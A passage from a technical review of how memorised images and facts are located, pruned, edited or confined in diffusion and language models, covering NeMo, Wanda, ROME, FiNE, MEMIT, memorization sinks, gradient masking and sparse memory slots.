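This produces too many candidates, so NeMo switches them back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. It drops any that can be switched back on without bringing back the memorisation. This reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim captions and from 674.5 to 21 for template captions. A single neuron was enough for 28 verbatim captions, while about a third of the template captions needed 50 or more.

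Switching off the selected neurons lowered the typical similarity between a verbatim copy and its training image from 0.83 to 0.09. A score of 1 means the images are identical, and a score above 0.7 counts as a copy. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered the similarity only to 0.80. The model's general image quality hardly changed even with 750 of the selected neurons switched off.

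These neurons are therefore necessary for copying a picture from its caption, but they are unlikely to store it. A neuron in the first value layer has about 1,100 incoming and outgoing weights, far too few to specify a detailed picture. Some of the neurons are also used for several pictures. Two of them, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, account for 17% of the verbatim captions. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe single neurons as responsible for memorising images, but they also write that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out, which makes the neurons access points in the terms used here.

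### Pruning weights that many pictures share

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, pruned individual weights in the feed-forward layers instead. They used Wanda, a pruning method from language models that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input. They took the top-scoring 1% of weights in each row of a layer's second matrix and set to zero those that scored higher on memorised captions than on an empty one.

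Ten different sets of ten captions led to largely the same weights. Pruning the weights found with one set also reduced copying for captions outside it. These weights are few, but memorised pictures share them, so this is not evidence that each picture has its own weights.

### The same pictures from other inputs

Both studies mainly tested whether the original captions still produced the pictures. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, searched for other inputs that would make the pruned model produce the same pictures. They counted a picture as reproduced if at least one of ten generated images was a copy. The table covers the 112 verbatim captions and, for comparison, images the model had never memorised.

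| Treatment | Reproduced from the caption | Reproduced from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda, 1% of weights | 0% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0% | 2% |
| Never-memorised images, no treatment | 0% | 0–2% |

The comparison with never-memorised images is essential because an input consists of 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the compressed image. Enough searching can find an input that itself supplies a picture the model has not stored, so Kowalczuk and colleagues limited the search. With three times that much searching, the model reproduced 25% of never-memorised images, and with twenty times as much, it reproduced all 100 they tried.

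The figures in the table depend on the search limit, but the difference between memorised and other images is large. After a fiftieth of the permitted search, the model pruned with NeMo reproduced 73% of the memorised images, which is strong evidence that its weights still contained most of the information needed to produce them.

### Does this show that storage is distributed?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation in these models is not local, and they give three arguments.

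They first point out that inputs from all over the input space can trigger the same picture. They searched for inputs that trigger one picture from 100 random starting points, and every search succeeded. The resulting inputs were even further apart than the starting points. This shows that a picture can be reached from inputs far from its caption, but it is little evidence about where the picture is stored, because many inputs could lead to one small store. The scatter also partly reflects the method, since nearly every search ended close to where it began.

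They then compared the activations that these inputs produce. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda examine, activations differed about as much between 100 triggers of one picture as between 100 captions of different memorised pictures. This is unsurprising for the value layers, because their activations are a linear function of the input, so widely separated inputs will usually produce different activations. An average over a whole layer could also hide a few neurons that respond alike to every trigger. In layers that work directly on the image, activations differed clearly more between pictures than between triggers of the same picture, especially deeper in the network. The activations for different triggers of one picture may therefore become more alike after the caption has entered the network.

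Their third argument is that the pruning methods select weights inconsistently. The researchers ran each method on different triggers for the same picture and measured agreement as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. For Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but layers where NeMo selected nothing counted as perfect agreement. NeMo and Wanda also differ in which layers they identify as important, though they search different kinds of layer by design.

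This argument bears more directly on storage, but low agreement could also mean that the methods are poor at finding the relevant weights. An agreement of 0.6 is also not especially low, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an agreement of about 0.005. More significantly, the weights selected for different triggers of one picture agreed about as well as those selected for captions of different pictures. This suggests that the selected weights are not specific to one picture, which fits the shared region that Chavhan and colleagues found.

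Stronger pruning provides better evidence about storage. The team applied NeMo five times in a row, each time using newly found triggers, and other inputs still recovered 99% of the pictures. The value-layer neurons that NeMo finds therefore seem to be replaceable routes to the pictures. With Wanda, pruning 3%, 5% and 10% of the weights reduced recovery to 32%, 8% and 1%. This gradual decline is consistent with many feed-forward weights each holding a little of many pictures. However, the pruning also caused severe general damage. FID, an image-quality measure where lower is better, rose from 14.4 in the original model to 37.3 with 10% of the weights pruned. A comparison with random pruning would show how much of the decline in recovery comes from this damage.

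More recent claims of locality also concern the route from the caption to the memorised picture. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, compared each cross-attention head's behaviour with and without the caption. Weakening the three heads that the caption affected most in each of four early layers greatly reduced copying, while weakening the three it affected least did almost nothing. They tested only the memorised captions, so the result does not show whether other inputs could recover the pictures. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that the caption's own words contribute little to copying. Most of the effect comes from a marker at the end of the caption and from the copies of it that fill unused positions. A narrow route can lead to information that the model stores more widely,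 as with the attention heads that pruning experiments found for memorised text.

### Fine-tuning the whole network

As an alternative to pruning, Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained all the weights of the network that removes the noise. For each memorised picture, they generated substitutes with similar content but different details. They then trained the model to produce these substitutes from inputs that still triggered the original, and mixed in ordinary images to preserve its other abilities. For 112 pictures, this took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

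Afterwards, the captions reproduced none of the pictures, and other inputs reproduced 2%, about the same as for never-memorised images. FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6, though the model followed prompts somewhat less well on another benchmark. The recovery rate stayed at 3% after further training on ordinary images, whereas further training sometimes brings back unlearned text in language models.

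The removal looks less complete under a longer search. A search twice as long, from random starting points, found other inputs that reproduced 29% of the memorised pictures. A search of the same length reproduced 8% of images the model had never memorised, though the comparison is approximate because the two searches started from different kinds of input. When the team trained with inputs found by a more thorough search, the 29% fell to 5%.

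For template memorisation, the team compared the foreground and background separately, using a measure from *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026). Other inputs recovered the foreground of 35% of these images after NeMo, 24% after Wanda and 7% after fine-tuning, which matches the rate for never-memorised images.

The researchers see the success of fine-tuning as support for their view that memorisation is spread across the network, though changing every weight does not show that every weight stored part of the picture. SISS, an earlier unlearning method, also retrains the whole network, yet the model still produced 39% of the pictures when given other inputs. The variety of inputs used in training may therefore matter more than the number of weights that change. But the team's procedure failed when they trained only small add-on matrices, even with ten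 times as many passes through the data, which suggests that removal requires fairly extensive changes.

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) argues that unlearning by fine-tuning is inefficient and often not robust. Its method instead steers the model away from memorised images during generation, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### Why so much depends on one model

Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the closely related 1.5. Kowalczuk and colleagues chose version 1.4 because it is the only model with a large public collection of captions known to trigger memorised images. Developers of later models removed more duplicates from their training data, which reduced memorisation. Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorised captions in Stable Diffusion 2.

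Later studies have found memorised images in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. Lian and colleagues used 219 captions with version 2.0, and *JaRS* (2026) uses memorised captions with version 2.1 and another model, Realistic Vision 5.1. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated their main test on 32 clearly memorised images in version 2.0. Other inputs recovered all 32 images after NeMo, 53% after Wanda and 6% after fine-tuning, so the main result is not unique to version 1.4.

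This evidence comes from only a small number of models. It is also limited because diffusion models mostly memorise images that appear many times in their training data, and this repetition may itself create several ways for a model to produce the same picture. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model stores something it has seen only once or twice.

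## Rewriting one fact with ROME and its successors

Editing has to replace one association with another and leave the model's other associations unchanged, whereas pruning only has to remove one. The best-known editor for language models is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). One of their examples is the Space Needle, which GPT-2 XL places in Seattle. To make the model answer Paris instead, they look for the layers that most affect the answer and then change the weights of one of them.

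### Causal tracing

The search, called causal tracing, runs the model on the same prompt under three conditions:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its internal vectors at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. With a similar prompt in the larger model GPT-J, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
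3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. They repeat this for every token and layer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues conclude that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies them to the position where the model answers. Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports in broadly the same way.

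Causal tracing changes activations, so it shows where information about the answer passes through the model, not which weights store it. When Niu and colleagues repeated the procedure, the division between MLP layers and attention did not appear for many facts.

### ROME's rank-one update

ROME treats the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, W, as a linear associative memory like the hand-built ones. The columns of W are the neurons' value vectors, but each key belongs to a subject rather than to a neuron. The key k\* for the Space Needle is the list of all the layer's activations at the last token of the name, averaged over 50 short random openings placed before the name.

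The new value v\* comes from gradient descent. The researchers look for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at the end of the name. A second term in the search discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. They then replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

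The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which patterns of activation are common. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and among all matrices with this property, Ŵ has the smallest squared error on the associations already in the layer.

The update is a column vector, Λ, multiplied by a row vector, so it moves the value vectors of the layer's neurons along the same direction, Λ, by different amounts. In GPT-J, the matrix it changes has about 67 million weights. The method does not select individual neurons, and Meng and colleagues note that their view of the layer differs from the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues.

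The formula also gives the side effects. For another subject with key k, the layer's output changes by s times the change for the Space Needle, where

s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

For the Space Needle itself, s is 1. For every other subject it should be close to 0.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. The edit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should keep the old answer, that answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the new answer more probable in every case, but the score for similar subjects fell to 40.4%. ROME separates subjects well, although these scores only compare two answers and don't measure whether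 the new one is the model's first choice.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

Averaged over many facts, ROME worked best at about the same middle layers that causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store the facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the match holds for individual facts. For many facts in GPT-J, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that editing methods usually change, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

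They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. The measure of success was

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. They then used linear regression to predict this score from the choice of layer, from the fact's tracing effect at that layer, or from both.

| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
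|---|---|
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13 with edit success). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

The result is less decisive than it looks in the table. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added most in an artificial task that required the model to give the right answer despite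 the same kind of noise that tracing uses.

Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same running sum. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer but doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes the same point about truthfulness, a general behaviour. Earlier work had selected 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads because their activations distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of correction at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

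Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best correction for each set of heads. With these corrections, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. The apparent advantage of the chosen heads came from using a weak correction. Even one head could be enough, since five of the 24 heads they tried singly worked equally well, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

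The result may not apply to single facts, because truthfulness is a broad behaviour that might be changed by editing many different parts of a model. But it suggests that a fairer test for single facts would give random neurons the best possible edit too. Dai and colleagues found that rewriting random neurons in BERT never produced the intended answer, but they used one fixed edit.

### Reversed relations and synonyms

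Niu and colleagues tested whether ROME changes a fact or only the response to particular words. If it changes the fact, a model edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". Similarly, a model edited to say that Anaxagoras's field is linguistics instead of philosophy should also call him a linguist.

| Model | Edited relation | Edited wording | Further test | Score on further test |
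|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.8% | Synonym | 52.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.4% | Reversed relation | 23.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.8% | Reversed relation | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonym | 58.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital of | 100% | Reversed relation | 33.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital | 100% | Reversed relation | 33.6% |

In another example, an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

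The synonym failures are more damaging than the reversal failures. The reversal test is somewhat harsh, because Rome would still be the capital of Italy after the edit, so "Italy" is not a wrong answer. Meng and colleagues had also said that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately and that changing both takes two edits. On that view, ROME replaces the association it targets and leaves the reverse one unchanged. Someone who wants to correct a model still has to find and edit every such association.

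### FiNE: editing about 20 neurons

ROME can also change a model's answers about other properties of the same subject. In one test, after an edit changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher, LLaMA-2 also gave a birthplace in the Czech Republic for her. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such errors with FiNE, which edits selected neurons instead of a whole matrix.

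FiNE scores each neuron at the last token of the prompt by multiplying its activation by how strongly its value vector promotes the old answer. It selects the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 per fact, and uses gradient descent to learn what to add to each one's value vector. It doesn't edit the last few layers, because changing them makes the model repeat itself. In LLaMA-2 7B, an edit changes about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME.

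The table gives percentages for LLaMA-2 7B, except for fluency, which measures how varied the generated text is. IKE puts relevant examples in the prompt without changing the weights.

| Method | Edited fact | Other names for the subject | Reasoning from the new fact | Other properties of the subject unchanged | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27.0 | 27.8 | 26.2 | – | 583 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 35.1 | 49.1 | 577 |
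| MEMIT | 98.0 | 76.2 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 562 |
| FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 41.5 | 92.6 | 542 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 34.6 | 89.4 | 561 |
| IKE | 100 | 99.1 | 71.2 | 73.6 | – |

FiNE nearly doubles ROME's score for leaving the subject's other properties unchanged, but makes the model's text somewhat less fluent. Most of this gain remains when FiNE edits random neurons instead. Choosing the right neurons mainly helps the edit apply to other names for the subject. The choice matters more in GPT-J, where random neurons lower the success rate from 99.8% to 85.6%. Knowledge neurons did even worse in GPT-J: an earlier version of *Precise Localization of Memories* applied FiNE's editing step to neurons chosen by Dai and colleagues' method, and only 66.6% of edits succeeded, possibly because that method selects fewer neurons. These comparisons extend Wang and Veitch's argument to single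 facts, since a good enough edit at random neurons usually works.

The benchmark also favours FiNE, because at most 0.9% of the prompts that test for side effects ask about a subject other than the edited one. One of the neurons FiNE selected in GPT-J for an Indian actress's citizenship promotes "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai", and probably contributes to facts about many other Indians. The prompts hardly test what happens to those facts after the edit.

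### Ripple effects

An edit should also change the facts that follow from it, which researchers call its ripple effects. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. None of the weight editors in the table does this well. FiNE raises accuracy on questions that require reasoning from the new fact from 26.2% to only 41.5%, while IKE reaches 71.2%. In LLaMA-3 8B, however, IKE produced the new fact itself in only 61.8% of cases.

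Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared weight editors with a simple retrieval method that looks up the new information when a question needs it. Retrieval did better under every condition they tested, and the weight editors consistently damaged the models' core abilities. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead trains the model directly on the consequences of each new fact, by embedding the fact in a story and having the model reason from it. Over five successive batches of edits, accuracy on earlier batches fell only modestly.

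### Thousands of edits

ROME writes one fact at a time, and in GPT-J it was already failing when Pan and colleagues used it for 100 facts. MEMIT instead looks for one change, Δ, that fits all the new facts together, and spreads it over several layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the general problem as minimising

λ₁ ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂ ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²,

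where K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ those of associations to preserve. The first term measures errors on the new facts and the second measures damage to the old ones. As λ₁ grows without limit, the new facts must fit exactly, as in ROME. As λ₂ does, Δ can use only directions that the preserved keys do not use, which is the idea behind AlphaEdit.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and the model lost new facts as well as general language ability. Editing still worked when Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 edits together. The layers therefore have room for that many new facts, and the failures come from the way successive changes accumulate.

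For MEMIT, which calculates each change without regard to earlier edits, Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of the weights that grows in proportion to the number of edits. For methods that account for the keys of earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, the bound grows only logarithmically. Liu and colleagues also derive an update that keeps a running sum of key products, kkᵀ, from all edits so far. Apart from rounding errors, each step gives the same matrix as editing all those facts at once, and the bound no longer grows with the number of edits.

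Others attribute the damage to edits disturbing particular directions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link general abilities to the strongest directions in the weight matrices and report that protecting those directions helps in runs of up to 20,000 edits. Ren and colleagues instead point to the weakest directions in the activations, where a small change is large compared with the usual signal. Both could be right, since one account concerns weights and the other activations. But Ren and colleagues divide each change by the direction's usual strength, so weak directions would score highest even if an edit disturbed all directions equally.

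Making several edits about one subject may be especially difficult because their keys are nearly the same. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for this case. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method's overall score was 67.3% after 20 successive edits and 59.2% after 40.

### What an editor needs from a key

The small memories from earlier show why an editor does not need dedicated neurons. In both four-neuron layers, s is 0 for France, Japan and Peru, so using ROME's formula to change Ireland's capital from Dublin to Cork affects no other country, just as deleting the Irish fact didn't.

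When keys overlap, editing one fact also changes the scores for others. In the memory with eight countries, s is ½ for Kenya. If the edit makes Ireland's key yield 1 for Cork and 0 for everything else, Kenya's score for Nairobi falls from 1 to ¾ and its score for Cork rises from 0 to ½. Kenya's answer is still right, but its margin over the best wrong answer has fallen from ½ to ¼. A few more edits like this could make it wrong.

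A key also has to distinguish the fact from related facts that the edit should leave unchanged. GPT-type models read from left to right, so the activations at the end of "Space Needle" cannot depend on whether the following words are about its city, its height or its architect. ROME's key distinguishes the Space Needle from other landmarks but is the same for all its properties, so only the choice of v\* can separate them. A neuron dedicated to one person or place, like the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, would have the same limitation. FiNE edits at the end of the prompt, where the model has read both the subject and the relation, which may be why editing even random neurons leaves the subject's other properties mostly intact. A neuron dedicated to the whole fact (Space Needle, city, Seattle) would distinguish it from facts about other landmarks and from other facts about the Space Needle. A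 combination of shared neurons can do the same, provided it overlaps little with the combinations for other facts.

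## Training a network to keep memorised text in assigned neurons

To edit or prune a trained network, researchers have to find the right weights. They can instead decide before training which neurons will hold memorised material, and delete those neurons after training. Example-tied dropout does this for image classifiers, and several methods introduced since 2024 do it for language models.

### Memorised stories and random strings

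Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tested how well existing methods remove memorised text from ordinarily trained models. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The training data included 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used Hard Concrete pruning and integrated gradients to look for the neurons responsible for the memorised text, and switched off growing shares of them.

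Pruning worked poorly on both kinds of text. Integrated gradients did less damage to predictions on new stories and removed the random strings very well, but it was much less effective at removing the repeated stories. With either method, removing stories harmed the model more than removing strings did.

This fits the earlier finding that models fill in much of a memorised natural passage with their general language ability. Ghosal and colleagues prove, for a simplified two-layer linear network, that training does not store a natural passage in a separate direction even when one is available. Gradient descent in this network ends at the solution with the smallest weights, and reusing existing directions takes smaller weights than adding a new one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the general solution needs only small weights, so it shows only that training can favour entangled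 storage. The experiment is also limited, because a better search might have found neurons that these two methods missed.

### Sink neurons

Memorization Sinks, the method that gives the paper its name, changes the training itself:

1. In every MLP layer, the researchers set aside 30% of the neurons as a pool of sinks. The other 70% are shared and stay active for all text.
2. Each passage has an identity number, which selects 30% of the sinks. The selection is random but stays the same whenever the passage returns.
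3. The model trains on the passage in the usual way, with the shared neurons and the passage's sinks switched on and all other sinks off.
4. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks.

A layer of the 344-million-parameter model has 4,096 neurons, of which about 2,867 are shared and 1,229 are sinks. Each passage uses about 369 sinks, and two passages typically have 111 of them in common. The sinks are therefore reserved for memorisation in general rather than for individual passages.

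The shared neurons can still memorise text under this procedure. The researchers attribute their weaker memorisation to interference, in which updates from other text gradually erase what a neuron has memorised. Suppose each step uses one passage and a given passage returns every 40 steps. Between appearances, the shared neurons receive 39 updates from other text, but a sink receives only about 12, so the sinks retain the passage better. Once the sinks predict it well, little error remains, and its next appearance barely changes the shared neurons. General patterns do not fade like this because new text keeps reinforcing them.

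With the sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. Switching off the sinks raised the sink model's loss on these stories to about two-thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, so the shared neurons still held part of the text.

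Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on web text. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. They did not test whether specially designed prompts could still extract the stories. The method tolerated errors in 10% of the repeated passages' identity numbers but worked much less well with errors in 50%.

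### One masked update

Gradient masking assigns storage more strictly, by preventing labelled text from updating any part of the network except its assigned neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, both with an activation of 1 on some passage, and neuron 2 is assigned to such passages. Each has a value of 0.2, so the output is 0.4, but the correct output is 1. With the loss ½(output − 1)², the gradient for each value is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and a learning rate of 0.5 would raise each value by 0.3 without the mask. The mask multiplies neuron 1's gradient by zero, so its value stays at 0.2 while neuron 2's rises to 0.5.

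| | Value of neuron 1 | Value of neuron 2 | Output | Output without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Masked update | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Deleting neuron 2 after the masked update removes everything the layer learned from the passage, but deleting it after the ordinary update leaves half of that learning in neuron 1.

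*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general form of this approach. In its language models, it masked gradients as they flowed back through the activations of a few layers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that this still lets labelled text change the neurons' value vectors. It masks the gradients of the weights instead, as in the example, and does so in every layer.

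Masking can also make the rest of the network depend on the assigned neurons. Suppose an ordinary sentence activates both neuron 1 and neuron 2, the neuron assigned to memorised text, and needs an output of 1. Its updates reach only neuron 1, whose value stops rising at 0.5 because neuron 2 supplies the other 0.5. Deleting neuron 2 then halves the output for that sentence. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. When they tried gradient masking on TinyStories, the model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, and deleting the assigned neurons did more harm the longer the model had trained.

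Sinks reduce this dependence because most of them are off at any moment. Shilov and colleagues reduce it by switching off the assigned neurons whenever the model trains on text labelled as ordinary. In the example, neuron 1 would then have to reach a value of 1 by itself.

### Removing virology and biology

Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing on a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After they briefly retrained the model on web text and two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. The lasting effect was therefore modest, and it was selective only after retraining.

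Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text, and they assigned it 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each block. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. In the table, 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less computation.

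| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on other topics because they used the saved training time to learn them. Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and only slightly reduced performance on unrelated topics, but it harmed neighbouring fields far more than the weak filter did. The removal was also hard to reverse. After either gradient masking or strict filtering, a model needed 350 steps of retraining on biology text to match an ordinary model, compared with 50 steps after RMU.

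This success came partly from the model having learned little biology. Its penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion. A looser version with 256 assigned neurons let biology text update some of the other weights. Its penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards.

### Text without labels

Gradient masking is most useful when some of the unwanted text is unlabelled, since a developer with perfect labels could leave all of it out of training. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Filtering by label would have kept all of those tokens in the training data. After they deleted the weights assigned to Spanish, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

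The explanation, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption, is that labelled text first makes the assigned neurons good at predicting Spanish. These neurons then also help to predict unlabelled Spanish, which leaves less for other neurons to learn. Measurements support this, since unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the assigned weights. Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect when they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of a model's residual stream. Unrouted tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also lined up with that dimension.

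In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small separate module to each MLP layer for every sensitive field, such as virology or cybersecurity. With complete labels, switching off the modules gave results close to those of data filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In an 800-million-parameter model with only half the data labelled, performance on the removed fields matched that of an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. A model can predict much of a virology paper from general language ability, which may explain why even the lower figure is 60%.

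### A combination of neurons for every article

Switching off all the sinks removes everything memorised in them. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, adapted the method so that a developer can remove one source and keep the rest. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article's title selected 100 of the sinks.

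Each sink neuron serves 75,000 articles on average, so no neuron is dedicated to one article. But two articles typically share only one or two of their 100 sinks, so each article's combination of sinks is nearly exclusive to it.

To remove an article, the researchers switched on the sinks of the most similar other article instead of its own. The model then failed on most facts found only in the removed article, but it kept facts that other articles also stated. On both kinds of fact, it closely matched a model retrained without the article. This method leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the model and knows the title could in principle select the article's sinks again. Setting those sinks to zero would prevent this, but in any given layer, about 72% of other articles use at least one of the same 100 sinks. Most of those articles would lose only one or two sinks per layer, and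 the researchers did not measure the effect.

### Memory slots

Some architectures replace an MLP layer with a much larger memory. Like a neuron, each memory slot has a key vector and a value vector, but for each token the model reads only the few slots whose keys match best. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 1 million slots in one layer. The model made four lookups per token, each reading 32 slots.

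They wanted to teach the model new facts without making it forget old ones, so they updated only the slots that a new fact used unusually often. For each batch of paraphrases of one fact, they scored every slot by

score = (the slot's share of all reads in the batch) × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1)),

where B is the number of batches of general text used for comparison, here 1,000, and b is the number of those in which the model read the slot. A slot with 2% of the reads that appears in all 1,000 general batches scores 0.02 × ln 1 = 0. A slot with only 0.5% of the reads that appears in nine general batches scores about 0.023. The researchers updated the 500 highest-scoring slots.

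After the model had learned 1,000 facts through slot updates, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%. Fine-tuning all the weights lowered the score by 89%, and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, lowered it by 71%. Some of this advantage came from using a different optimiser, but slot updates still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same one.

Each fact was spread across multiple slots. The model typically read the same 100 to 500 slots for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it, though updating 25 was enough to learn some facts. When the researchers updated every slot that a batch had read, the model forgot more, so many of those slots must also serve other text. Memory slots therefore make storage sparse but not fully dedicated. The experiments tested adding facts, not deleting them.

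Other researchers have added memory layers to models after their original training, as in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) and *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026). Engram, a different design described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), is a table in which a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into row numbers. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two of its blocks. Anyone can calculate which rows a phrase uses, but different phrases may use the same row, and the row for a person's name may not contain the facts about that person.

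### What assigned storage costs

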